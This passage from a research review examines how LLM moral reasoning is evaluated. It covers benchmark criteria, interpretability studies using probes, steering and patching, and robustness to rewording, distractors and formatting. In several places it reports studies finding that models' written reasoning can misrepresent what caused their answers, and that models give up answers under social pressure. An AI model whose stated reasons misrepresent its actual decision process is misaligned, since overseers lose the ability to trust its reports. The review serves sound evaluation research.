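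Professional philosophers did no better than other people in this experiment. They may have no advantage on everyday conflicts, or untrained judges may not recognise their advantage. The second possibility is a reason to use expert criteria, as MoReBench does, but only if the criteria are good.

### Are the experts' criteria too narrow?

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that MoReBench makes models look worse than they are. They point out that the experts wrote lists of criteria while the models wrote free-form analyses, and that nobody would put every relevant consideration into a single answer. They therefore asked models to write lists of criteria, as the experts had. Lazar had also worked on *Beyond Verdicts* and the five-skills study, which cast more doubt on what existing tests show.

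When Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 listed the considerations in 100 scenarios, their lists covered 84% to 89% of the content of the experts' lists, by weight. The same models' free-form answers scored 68 to 72. These scores are for final answers, so they aren't comparable with scores for thinking traces. The models could evidently list many considerations that they left out of their free-form answers.

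However, very small models did almost as well. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81% of the experts' content, although its free-form answers scored only 54. Either small models can identify moral considerations nearly as well as large ones, or the judge gives too much credit when it compares two lists. Zhu and Lazar favour the first explanation. They could test the second by measuring how much of one philosopher's list is covered by another philosopher's list, and by a list for the wrong scenario.

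Across 100 scenarios, Zhu and Lazar also counted more points that appeared only in a model's list (5,748) than only in an expert's (2,542). These totals cover eleven models, so an expert's point can be counted up to eleven times, once for each model that missed it. Almost half of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as presenting a dilemma in a balanced way or linking the reasoning to the conclusion. The two sides were about even on consequences, harm and benefit, with 878 extra points from models and 917 from experts.

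#### Rewriting the criteria

Zhu and Lazar used two language models to edit the experts' criteria in MoReBench. Under the benchmark's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include and should not depend on one line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark against this rule and proposed new wording for those that failed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. The edits changed 44% of the criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3.

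Some of the original criteria do seem too demanding. Zhu and Lazar found 5,181 pairs in which an expert's criterion and a model's criterion made the same or nearly the same point, and had the judge mark the same answers against both. The answers met the expert's version 81% of the time and the model's 89%. Each criterion was supposed to test one thing, but the experts had often added an extra requirement, for example that a solution be humane as well as suitable.

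But a criterion can also be specific because a good argument has to be specific. "Considers the effects on the people involved" is easier to satisfy than a criterion that names a patient whose treatment would stop. If the rewriting made criteria vaguer, higher scores would be unsurprising. After the change, the small model Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9, which leaves less room for a better argument to earn a higher score. The original criteria barely separated the two models either, with scores of 69.7 and 70.2.

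Zhu and Lazar show that a score of 70 is not evidence of poor moral reasoning, since it depends so much on the wording and nobody knows what human experts would score on the same task. Their evidence that models reason well is weaker, because language models edited the criteria and another language model marked the answers. Zhu and Lazar also acknowledge that such criteria can't be used to check whether an argument is logically valid or whether its recommendation follows from its reasons.

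Philosophers could settle much of the dispute by comparing the old and new wording of the criteria, without knowing which is which, and judging whether each change removed a necessary demand or an unnecessary one. Other philosophers could answer the same scenarios and have their answers marked against both sets of criteria. If they also scored about 70 on the original set, those criteria would be too narrow. If they scored 90 on it while the models still scored 70, the original pessimism would look justified.

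### Connecting the reasons to the verdict

Suppose a model reads that Jenny burned her partner by accident and says she deserves a little blame. A fairness vector could show that the sentence is close to "harmful" and far from "joyous", but it would show the same whatever verdict a model gave. The factor weights could show how much a burn usually raises this model's ratings of blame. SHAP values, which Liu and colleagues used for decisions about punishment, could estimate how much the burn raised the rating in this one verdict. Only the written argument contains the reasons the model gives, such as Jenny not expecting the burn.

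The reasons a model gives may not be what produced its verdict. A model could mention Jenny's ignorance because people usually do, but blame her just as much if she had known. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 evaluations, and none investigated whether a model's justifications were the basis of its verdicts. A model could score highly on MoReBench with an argument that had no influence on its conclusion.

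Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasons affect its verdicts by comparing them with factor weights, without looking inside the model. If the stated reason for blaming Jenny less is that she didn't expect the burn, the verdict should be harsher in a version where she did. Over many stories, a researcher could record how often each feature appears in the model's arguments and how much it shifts the verdicts, which is its weight. A feature that appears often is probably not a real reason if its weight is near zero. The same records would also reveal hidden influences, which are features with large weights that never appear in the arguments. The narrator's gender, which affected blame in Si and colleagues' conflicts, may be one, since it is unlikely to appear among a model's stated reasons.

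## What do a model's internal workings show about its moral judgements?

A model's stated reasons may have played no part in its verdict, so researchers also examine the activity inside the model and change it to see whether the verdict changes. They have found that models hold a great deal of information about moral matters. They have found it much harder to show which of that information affects a judgement, or that any part of a model deals specifically with morality.

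### Are stated reasons reliable?

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that the reasoning a model writes out can systematically misrepresent what caused its answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found the same problem in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, two models trained to reason at length. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of models' moral explanations, cites both results.

Explanations can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked a model a question and had it explain its answer. Other models then predicted how it would answer a similar question, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers calculated how much the explanation helped:

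gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictions were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on subjects such as heart disease and whom a driverless car should spare, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, so a model's explanations seem to draw on information about itself that an outside observer doesn't have.

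But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this dilemma.

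An explanation can predict a model's answers well without describing how the model reached them. For example, a person can correctly predict that they will be irritable before lunch but be wrong about why.

### Reading, pushing and swapping

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds something to those numbers. The model uses the numbers from the last layer to choose the next token.

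Probes read information from these numbers, and steering adds a direction to them. Another method, *patching*, copies activity from one run of a model into another. Suppose a model rates Jenny's blame at 2 out of 10 when she did not expect the burn and at 8 when she did. A researcher saves the activity at one point in the model as it reads the version where she expected the burn, then inserts it at the same point as the model reads the other version. If the rating rises from 2 to 5, the activity at that point accounts for about half of the difference. Researchers can also patch activity between two versions of a model reading the same story.

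A probe alone can't show that a model uses the information the probe detects. For instance, a probe could probably detect that the welder's name is Jenny even if the name has no effect on how much blame the model assigns her.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, found a clear case of this outside morality. People take different risks after a loss they have settled than after one that is still on paper. Using 756 pairs of prompts, they found a direction in layer 18 of Gemma 3 4B that separated settled results from open ones, including on new prompts. They then steered the model along this direction while it chose a bet of between 1 and 1,000 francs. The median change in the bet was zero at every steering strength. The average bet rose by about 12 francs when they steered towards "open" and by 7 to 15 francs when they steered towards "settled". If the direction controlled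 betting, one of these should have raised the average bet and the other lowered it.

A model may still use information even if an attempt to steer it with that information fails. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) examined cases in which a model registers what someone means but doesn't act on it. Steering with the difference between two averages, the usual way to find a direction, gave poor control. A direction taken from a trained classifier and added at a later layer did make the model act on the person's meaning. Walsh and Barkett might have found an effect with another direction or layer.

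### Where does the side-effect effect come from?

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli tried to locate the side-effect effect inside three models. They used 80 short stories similar to the one about the chairman, half with a harmful side effect and half with a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The models rated from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally.

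The researchers collected 283 ratings of each story from each model, before and after fine-tuning. The human ratings come from an earlier study in which 22 people judged 20 of the stories.

| | Harmful side effect | Helpful side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretrained | 5.59 | 5.35 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 3.61 | 3.55 | 0.06 |
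| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pretrained | 4.76 | 4.25 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |

The gap grew with fine-tuning in every model, and in the larger Gemma 2 27B it reached 6.07, almost twice the human figure. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates the bias. They may be right, but a pretrained model has not been trained to answer questions. If the numbers it produced had depended little on the story, its gap would also have been close to zero. They could have checked that it was able to do the task by asking it whether Bill knew what would happen.

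To find where the effect arises, the researchers first compared each layer's average activity on harmful stories with its average on helpful ones. The difference was small throughout the pretrained models but large in the middle and late layers of the fine-tuned ones. This comparison can't isolate judgements of intention, because the two sets of stories also differ in their words and in how pleasant they are.

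They then patched the models one layer at a time, replacing the fine-tuned model's activity at that layer with the pretrained model's and letting the fine-tuned model finish the calculation. Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap to 0.00 in Llama and Mistral and to 0.03 in Gemma. The researchers take this as evidence that the bias sits in a specific set of layers and that patching one critical layer removes it.

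However, the patch replaces much more than layer 11's own contribution. Every layer adds to the same running list, so the activity at layer 11 contains the results of all the layers up to that point. Patching Llama there in effect joins the first 11 layers of the pretrained model to the last 21 of the fine-tuned one. The result shows that those later layers can't produce the effect without the changes that fine-tuning made earlier, but not that layer 11 contains the effect. A patch at the last layer would also shrink the gap, because it would restore almost the whole pretrained model. The researchers could test a single layer by replacing only what that layer adds.

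The patched models had smaller gaps than the pretrained ones, which is also odd. A model that gave every story the same rating would have a gap of zero without judging intention. The paper reports the gaps after patching but not the ratings.

Patching seems to have undone a good deal of the fine-tuning, judging by scores on four general tests. Average scores fell by no more than 1.5 percentage points, but Mistral lost 9.8 points on a test of common misconceptions and gained 5.9 on a test of exam questions. Both new scores were closer to the pretrained model's than to the fine-tuned model's.

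### Directions for moral values

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for broader moral concepts using moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each one, they had about 200 one-sentence scenarios in which someone violates it, such as a teenager laughing at a stranger who fumbles with their groceries. Another set described breaches of mere social convention.

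The researchers ran the scenarios through seven pretrained models and their chat versions. To get a direction for care, for example, they subtracted a model's average activity on breaches of convention from its average activity on violations of care. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral value. In all seven pretrained models, each of the five directions separated posts about its value from the comparison texts. The separation was modest, at 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, so the two groups overlapped heavily. The directions were already present before chat training, which strengthened some and weakened others.

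The researchers then steered each model along each direction while it answered a questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and value, agreement with the matching statements rose almost linearly with steering strength. At the strengths they used, steering lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points.

The figure of 68 out of 70 is less impressive because the researchers used the layer that responded best in each case. A small push in almost any direction changes an answer roughly in proportion to the strength of the push, and among dozens of layers, at least one would probably shift the answer the desired way by chance. Repeating the search with random directions would show how often that happens. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own steering experiments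 on OLMo 2 7B. Those experiments included no comparison with random directions, so the paper presents them as preliminary and not as proof that the model uses the directions being tested.

A second questionnaire, about general values such as tradition and benevolence, gives Yu and colleagues better evidence because they had already chosen the layer. Pushing the models from authority towards care changed these answers in the expected direction in 76% of 84 cases, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the 84 cases overlap, since several values are averages of others. The expected shift in political views appeared in only four of the 14 models.

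A model that agrees more strongly that compassion matters won't necessarily blame someone more for causing a burn. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) comes closer to testing judgements of particular acts. It identifies separate internal directions for judging by rules and by consequences. Steering a Qwen model along these directions changed its answers about as much as rewriting the question to ask about rules instead of consequences. This is good evidence that the directions affect answers, but they may represent the question's wording more than a way of reasoning about the act.

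### Ethical theories in written reasoning

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B reason through up to 1,200 scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including a duty-based theory, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. The top-scoring theory changed from one step to the next 55% to 58% of the time.

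The researchers then trained probes to predict these scores from the activity of the two open-weight models, Llama and Qwen. The probes did best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen, where their prediction error was 22% and 17% lower than that of a baseline that used only the step number. Many other layers did nearly as well, including 26 of Llama's 81, so the best layer is not a special location for ethical theory. Because the probes read the activity after the model had written each step, they could succeed by detecting words such as "duty" in the model's text, whether or not a theory had guided its judgement.

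Without steering, both models were slightly more accurate when they kept to one theory than when they switched. With steering, this advantage grew from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points in Qwen, but in Llama an advantage of 1.3 points became a disadvantage of 0.2. As Huang and colleagues point out, the steered models ran in a compressed form and the unsteered ones did not, so compression may explain part of the change.

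In a separate test, steering seemed to reduce switching most at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen, far from the layers that were easiest to read. But Huang and colleagues only altered saved activity and read it with a probe. The models never produced an answer from the altered activity, and the researchers base no causal claim on this test.

### Is there anything specifically moral inside?

A component can affect a moral answer without being specific to morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) gives the example of a model completing the sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally". A component that shifts the next word from "wrong" to "justified" might respond to the moral content, help judge conduct by any standard, or respond to the word "morally".

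To separate these possibilities, they wrote pairs of phrases that differ by one to three tokens, with one version better than the other:

| Standard | Example of a pair |
|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting or mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | Inspecting or forgetting the tent before a camping trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting or avoiding the host at a party |
| Aesthetics | Trimming or hacking a mansion's hedges |
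| Evidence | Verifying or trusting a surprising statistic |

Other pairs described things instead of conduct, such as a good or a bad harvest. Five people who did not know the study's purpose rated the pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 that most raters understood as intended. They gave these pairs, with and without the word "morally", to 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

The components they tested were *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Using a separate set of moral and neutral pairs, they had already picked the ten heads in each model that looked most specifically moral. They then patched every head in turn on the new pairs and calculated each head's share of the total effect:

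share = size of this head's effect / sum of the sizes of all heads' effects

If the ten heads were specialised for morality, their share would be larger on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or evidence. The ratio of the first share to the second was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it did not, so the heads do not appear to be specialised for morality.

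With "morally" in the prompt, removing the ten heads reduced the models' preference for the better version of a moral pair by 23%, and by 28% for pairs judged by other standards. On 400 sentences from the ETHICS collection, removing them reduced the difference the models showed between acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten random heads. But without "morally" in the prompt, the heads were just as active for winning or losing a raffle, where there is no conduct to judge. They seem to be part of a general system for telling good from bad.

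The models represent which standard applies. When they completed a phrase with "is a matter of", they favoured the standard the raters had chosen 81% to 92% of the time. This information had little influence on the verdict. When the researchers removed the direction that carries it from eight of the models, the preference on moral pairs fell by only 2% to 11% in seven of them, though this was a larger fall than on the other pairs.

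#### What this means for earlier claims

Many earlier studies called a component moral because it reacted differently to moral and neutral text, or because changing it changed a moral answer. That standard is far too easy to meet. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 attention heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral ones, so a larger effect is weak evidence that any one head is specifically moral. Testing a component on the same sentences used to find it also makes it look more specialised than it is.

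Cue words are another source of error. Researchers often use a program called a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activity into a small number of recurring patterns, called features. Liga and colleagues found many features that separated moral prompts from neutral ones, but most of them were responding to the word "morally". These features responded at least 70% as strongly to a sentence about a harvest that ended in "is morally" as to a moral one. Without that word, they barely responded even to moral phrases. If a study's moral prompts all contain such a word and its neutral prompts don't, researchers could easily mistake a feature that detects the word for one that represents a moral concept.

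*Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), an exploratory study, relied on automatically written descriptions of what each neuron responds to. Such a description can suggest a hypothesis, but it doesn't show whether a neuron that responds to cruelty also responds to bad manners.

The directions that Yu and colleagues found are less open to this criticism because the researchers used breaches of convention for comparison. The individual features they found are more doubtful. One that they assigned to authority responds to text about organisational management, and one assigned to fairness responds to text about grading the quality of medical studies. These features may respond to a topic or a style of writing more than to a moral concern.

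Liga and colleagues' conclusion is also limited, because they studied sentence completion without the format that chat models use in conversation. When the models chose between two options labelled A and B, removing the ten heads had more effect than removing any of the random sets in only six or seven of the 14 models. A chat model's considered judgement of a long story may depend on other components.

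### Intention, outcome and agency

Internal evidence can help explain why a factor has the weight it does. Suppose a model assigns Jenny the same blame whether or not she expected the burn, so her belief has a weight of zero. The model may not have represented her belief, or it may have represented it but not used it in the judgement. A probe for belief could help distinguish these cases, much as Wu and Shi compared a probe's readings of motives with a model's ratings.

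Steering can also show whether an influence changes how much weight a model gives to different considerations or only makes it harsher. In Tak and colleagues' experiments, steering models towards disgust seemed mainly to make them harsher. The models condemned acts more overall, but the link between how harmful an act seemed and how strongly they condemned it stayed largely the same, especially in models that wrote out their reasoning.

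None of these studies isolates intention, outcome or perceived agency. Mocking a child differs from comforting one both in what the person intends and in how the child feels afterwards. The stories about Bill keep his knowledge and indifference the same while the side effect changes from harmful to helpful, but they don't include a comparison between a harm that happens and one that luck prevents. None of the studies replaced a human actor with a machine. They also had to use open-weight models, because outside researchers can't examine the internal workings of the strongest closed models.

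A more direct experiment would patch the model's activity between versions of Jenny's story that differ only in what she believes, and between versions that differ only in whether her partner gets burnt. Researchers could find the relevant components with half of the stories and test them on the rest. They should also ask the model a factual question, such as whether the burn would surprise Jenny. If the same components change both answers, they probably represent her belief rather than its moral importance. Replacing Jenny with a robot would extend the test to agency.

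According to Cushman's theory, the harm itself matters for blame but not for wrongness. If a model worked in a similar way, patching the components that carry information about the burn would change its blame ratings much more than its wrongness ratings, while patching those that carry information about Jenny's belief would change both.

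## How can one tell whether such a test measures what it claims to?

Suppose a model blames Jenny less for an accidental burn than for a deliberate one, as people do. It may be taking her ignorance into account, it may have learned the published result from its training data, or it may be reacting to words such as "accidentally" without following the story. The ratings alone would look the same in each case. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and they assess it largely by ruling out other ways of getting the same score.

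### Published stories and small changes of wording

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios had a correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. The scenarios came from earlier psychology studies, so the model may have seen many of them in training. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues tested whether the agreement would hold if the scenarios' meaning changed. They altered a few words in each of 30 scenarios. For example, they changed cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" to cutting it off "to shave him".

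The researchers had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets, ten times each. One was Centaur, the version of Llama 3.1 trained on psychology experiments.

| | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | | | 2.20 |
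| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's average rating of the beard-cutting rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. People rated a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and one to release *rightfully* convicted prisoners at −1.35. GPT-4o mini rated the two campaigns almost the same, giving the second 3.81.

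The near-perfect correlations for the original wording are weak evidence of subtle moral judgement, because a model can achieve them just by telling good acts from bad ones. Every original scenario was clearly good or clearly bad, and no scenario's average rating from people fell between −1.96 and +2.40. Going by the published averages, a program that gave every good act one rating and every bad act another would correlate with people at 0.99.

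The correlations for the new wording also need a baseline. People's ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 0.54 with their ratings of the new ones, so a model that ignored the rewording could still score about 0.54. GPT-4o mini did no better than that. Llama and Centaur scored slightly higher, but 30 scenarios are too few to conclude much from the difference.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise to text with similar wording, not similar meaning. Their results fit that conclusion but don't show that the models remembered these particular scenarios. Some of the new versions are bizarre, such as closing a lift door before "an elderly mosquito" can get in, and a reader who assumed a misprint would give the old rating, though the instructions told both people and models that strange words were not errors. All four models are also old, and stronger ones may read the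 new wording better.

A paraphrase that keeps the meaning but changes most of the words would help distinguish these explanations. A model that relied on familiar wording would rate the paraphrase differently from the original but rate the shaved elder the same, while a model that followed the meaning would do the opposite. Liu, Shang and colleagues found that rewording twelve classic experiments made little difference to how well models matched people. But the models already matched people poorly, so rewording could not have reduced the agreement much.

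A model's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's and still differ greatly from them. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models with 940 people. Across 60 situations, the models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them in 52. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

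### Changes that should leave a verdict alone

A sound test needs some changes that should affect the verdict, like those to the beard and the prisoners, and some that shouldn't. If a model's blame rating depends as much on the weather as on what Jenny meant to do, the test isn't measuring how the model weighs intention.

In their study of Reddit conflicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four models changed 7.5% of their verdicts after trivial edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the time of day. Retelling the story in the first person without the forum's usual phrases changed 21.3% of verdicts, and retelling it in the third person changed 27.3%.

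Some verdicts would have changed without any edit. When asked three times about the same unedited post, GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict every time for 96.1% of posts, and DeepSeek V3 did so for 86.6%. Across the four models, the three verdicts differed for an average of 8.3% of posts, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that trivial edits have no more effect than chance. That comparison slightly understates the effect of trivial edits, because three replies are more likely to include a disagreement than two. A single new reply would differ from the most common of the three perhaps 3% to 6% of the time. Trivial edits therefore probably had a small effect beyond chance, and retelling the story had a large one.

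How often a verdict changed also depended on what it was:

| Original verdict | Share of verdicts that changed after an edit |
|---|---|
| No one at fault | 54.0% |
| Everyone at fault | 50.6% |
| Narrator at fault | 29.8% |
| Other person at fault | 8.9% |

These percentages are hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The other person was at fault in 55.6% of the original verdicts. If those verdicts changed 8.9% of the time and the others at least 29.8% of the time, the overall rate would be about 18% or more, but the paper gives 12.4%. Another passage gives the rate for "no one at fault" as 30.2%. Both passages describe that verdict as the most fragile, so the ranking of verdicts by fragility is probably more reliable than the exact figures.

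The order makes sense, because conflicts with no obvious culprit are close cases. When a model had already given a post different verdicts on identical requests, an edit was also about twice as likely to change its verdict. A test built from clear cases will therefore make any model look stable, and researchers can compare two models' stability only if both judged the same stories.

It is also debatable whether the narrator's voice should affect a judgement. People who describe their own quarrels tend to leave out their worst moments, so a careful reader might trust a third-person account more. In one post, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea, which makes her anxious. An edit replaced his closing question about whether he was in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", and three of the four models switched from blaming no one to blaming him. The phrasing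 alone may have changed their verdicts, or they may have used his certainty as evidence of how he treats her. Giving people the same pairs of posts would show whether their judgements change in the same way.

#### Smells, moods and social pressure

There is much less reason for some changes to affect a model's moral judgement. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put an unrelated passage before a moral question, such as one about a foul smell, a pleasant picnic or getting ready for work. They tested GPT-4.1 and three small models, each with three or four billion parameters.

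In easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant passages lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the right action by about 30 percentage points compared with no passage. But compared with neutral passages, unpleasant ones lowered this probability by at most 9 points in any model. Most of Llama's drop came from having extra text of any kind, and without the neutral passages, researchers would have attributed it to the unpleasantness. The emotional content did affect Gemma 3 4B's judgements of other people's everyday conduct. Unpleasant passages raised its probability of answering "wrong" by 48 points compared with no passage and 53 points compared with a neutral one.

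Surroundings can affect people too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics question whether such experiments are valid. These experiments measured whether people helped, not how they judged others, so they can't serve as a human baseline for Gemma's verdicts.

Researchers have compared the effect of emotions on models directly with their effect on people. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added an emotion to a first-person description, as in "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet". Positive emotions raised the ratings given by Qwen3 8B, the most sensitive of seven models, by an average of 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1 and Gemini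 3 Flash moved much less. Another set of sentences paired reasonable claims with unreasonable ones, such as expecting a boyfriend to buy dinner because it is your anniversary and expecting it because you cheated on him. In up to 20% of cases, an added emotion led a model to rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones.

Adding an emotion shifted the models' ratings systematically, but not the human annotators' ratings. The models may still have been right to react, because the emotion belongs to the person who acts and can reveal why they acted. One template begins "Out of", and cutting off a daughter's internet out of anger is a different act from doing so out of compassion. Remorse raised the models' ratings although it is a negative emotion, which suggests that they were responding to more than whether a word was pleasant.

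The contextual details that Sauter and Schirmer added to their dilemmas affect people's judgements, so a model unaffected by them would be stable but unlike its human baseline. People became 12 percentage points more willing to break a rule when doing so would help someone close to them, 11 points when the story described suffering vividly, and 8 points when it spelled out the benefits. Most of the 22 models also shifted towards breaking the rule, but for most of them spelling out the benefits had the largest effect.

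Social pressure is a harder case, because the opinion of others is sometimes good evidence. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine older models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer, without saying why. On factual questions, the models gave up wrong answers more often than right ones (40.2% against 31.8%). On moral questions from the ETHICS collection, they gave up wrong and right answers at almost the same rate (36.8% and 37.1%). Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't tell helpful pressure from misleading pressure on moral questions.

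However, before any pressure, the models' answers matched the collection's labels only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, dividing them into "right" and "wrong" is much like dividing them at random, and both groups should change at about the same rate. The study does show that the models often gave way to pressure. But GPT-4o also scored no better than chance, which suggests a problem with the questions or the two-choice format as much as with the models' response to pressure.

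#### The format of the question

In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) re-examined earlier tests in which models chose between two outcomes. Changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' answers. They concluded that the way those tests presented the options had distorted the results, and that the published conclusions about models' moral judgements did not hold.

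Verdicts still depend on the layout of the request when models write out their reasoning. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the layout for four reasoning models, 19.4% of the verdicts changed. Removing the instructions to judge changed 55% of ordinary models' verdicts. That figure is less certain because a language model had to sort the free-form replies into categories, and two people who sorted a sample of 100 replies agreed on only 66.1%.

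#### Do the factor weights survive?

An irrelevant change can move every rating without harming a test of intention. Suppose a model's blame ratings for four versions of a story change in one of two ways when the researcher adds a foul smell:

| | No smell | Smell, first possibility | Smell, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm meant or done | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Accident | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Failed attempt | 5 | 6 | 5 |
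| Intended harm | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| **Effect of intention** | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Effect of outcome** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The smell raises the ratings by one point on average in both cases. In the first, the model is harsher regardless of intention, so the effect of intention is still 3. In the second, the model is harsher only towards people who meant no harm, so the effect of intention falls to 1. Studies that report only how far verdicts moved, or how many changed, can't distinguish these cases. A researcher who wants to know whether a model weighs intention as people do should therefore recalculate the factor weights after each irrelevant change.

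### Noise in the human answers

Human averages are uncertain because they depend on who happened to take part. This puts a limit, called the noise ceiling, on how closely any model can match them.

Think of each story's observed average as a true average, which an unlimited number of similar people would give, plus an error. The reliability of the averages is the share of their variation that is real:

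reliability = variance of true averages / variance of observed averages

The errors have nothing to do with the model's ratings, so they don't help the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. They do make the observed averages vary more, which weakens the correlation:

correlation with observed averages = correlation with true averages × √reliability

A perfect model has a correlation of 1 with the true averages, so its expected correlation with the observed averages is the square root of their reliability. If the reliability is 0.81, the highest expected correlation is 0.90.

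For example, suppose 20 people rate each story and their ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The variance of the error in each average is 1.5² / 20, or about 0.11. If the averages for different stories have a standard deviation of 0.77, their variance is about 0.59. Error then makes up 19% of the variation, so the reliability is 0.81 and the highest score a model could be expected to reach is its square root, 0.90. A model that scores 0.85 has reached 94% of that ceiling, so it would be unfair to count the missing 0.15 as a failure of moral judgement. With 80 people per story, the reliability would rise to about 0.94 and the ceiling to 0.97.

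Researchers can estimate reliability by dividing the participants at random into two halves and correlating the halves' averages. Because each half has only half as many people, they then adjust the result upwards:

reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.68 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.81.

A model that scores well above the ceiling may have memorised the published averages. It would then reproduce the errors in those averages, which moral insight could not predict. With few stories, a model can also exceed the ceiling by luck.

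The ceiling can also help rule out noise as an explanation. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, about half of the 374 participants rated each version. Given how much their ratings varied, the averages for the new wording had a reliability of about 0.98 and a ceiling of about 0.99. Noise in the human answers therefore can't explain why the models' correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

#### When people disagree

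Even a precise average doesn't show how much people disagree. People's ratings of the campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93 on a scale from −4 to +4, so some people must have strongly approved while others strongly disapproved. GPT-4o mini's ten ratings had a standard deviation of 0.07. Even if the model's average had been right, its ratings would have wrongly suggested that almost everyone agreed.

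This narrowed spread matters most in contested cases. If 60% of people call an act wrong and a model calls it wrong every time, the model sides with the majority and appears to be correct, but the views of the other 40% never appear. A simple measure of the gap is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of shares:

gap = ½ × (|0.60 − 1.00| + |0.40 − 0.00|) = 0.40

It ranges from 0, when the answers have the same distribution, to 1, when they don't overlap. No model can match more than 60% of individual answers to this question without information about who is answering.

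Disagreement also affects how to interpret factor weights. An average outcome effect of one point could mean that everyone adds one point of blame when harm occurs, or that a quarter of people add four points and the rest add none. A model that added one point every time would match the average in both cases, but in the second it would not resemble any individual person. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need each participant to judge several stories, some with harm and some without.

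### Does the model know that it is a test?

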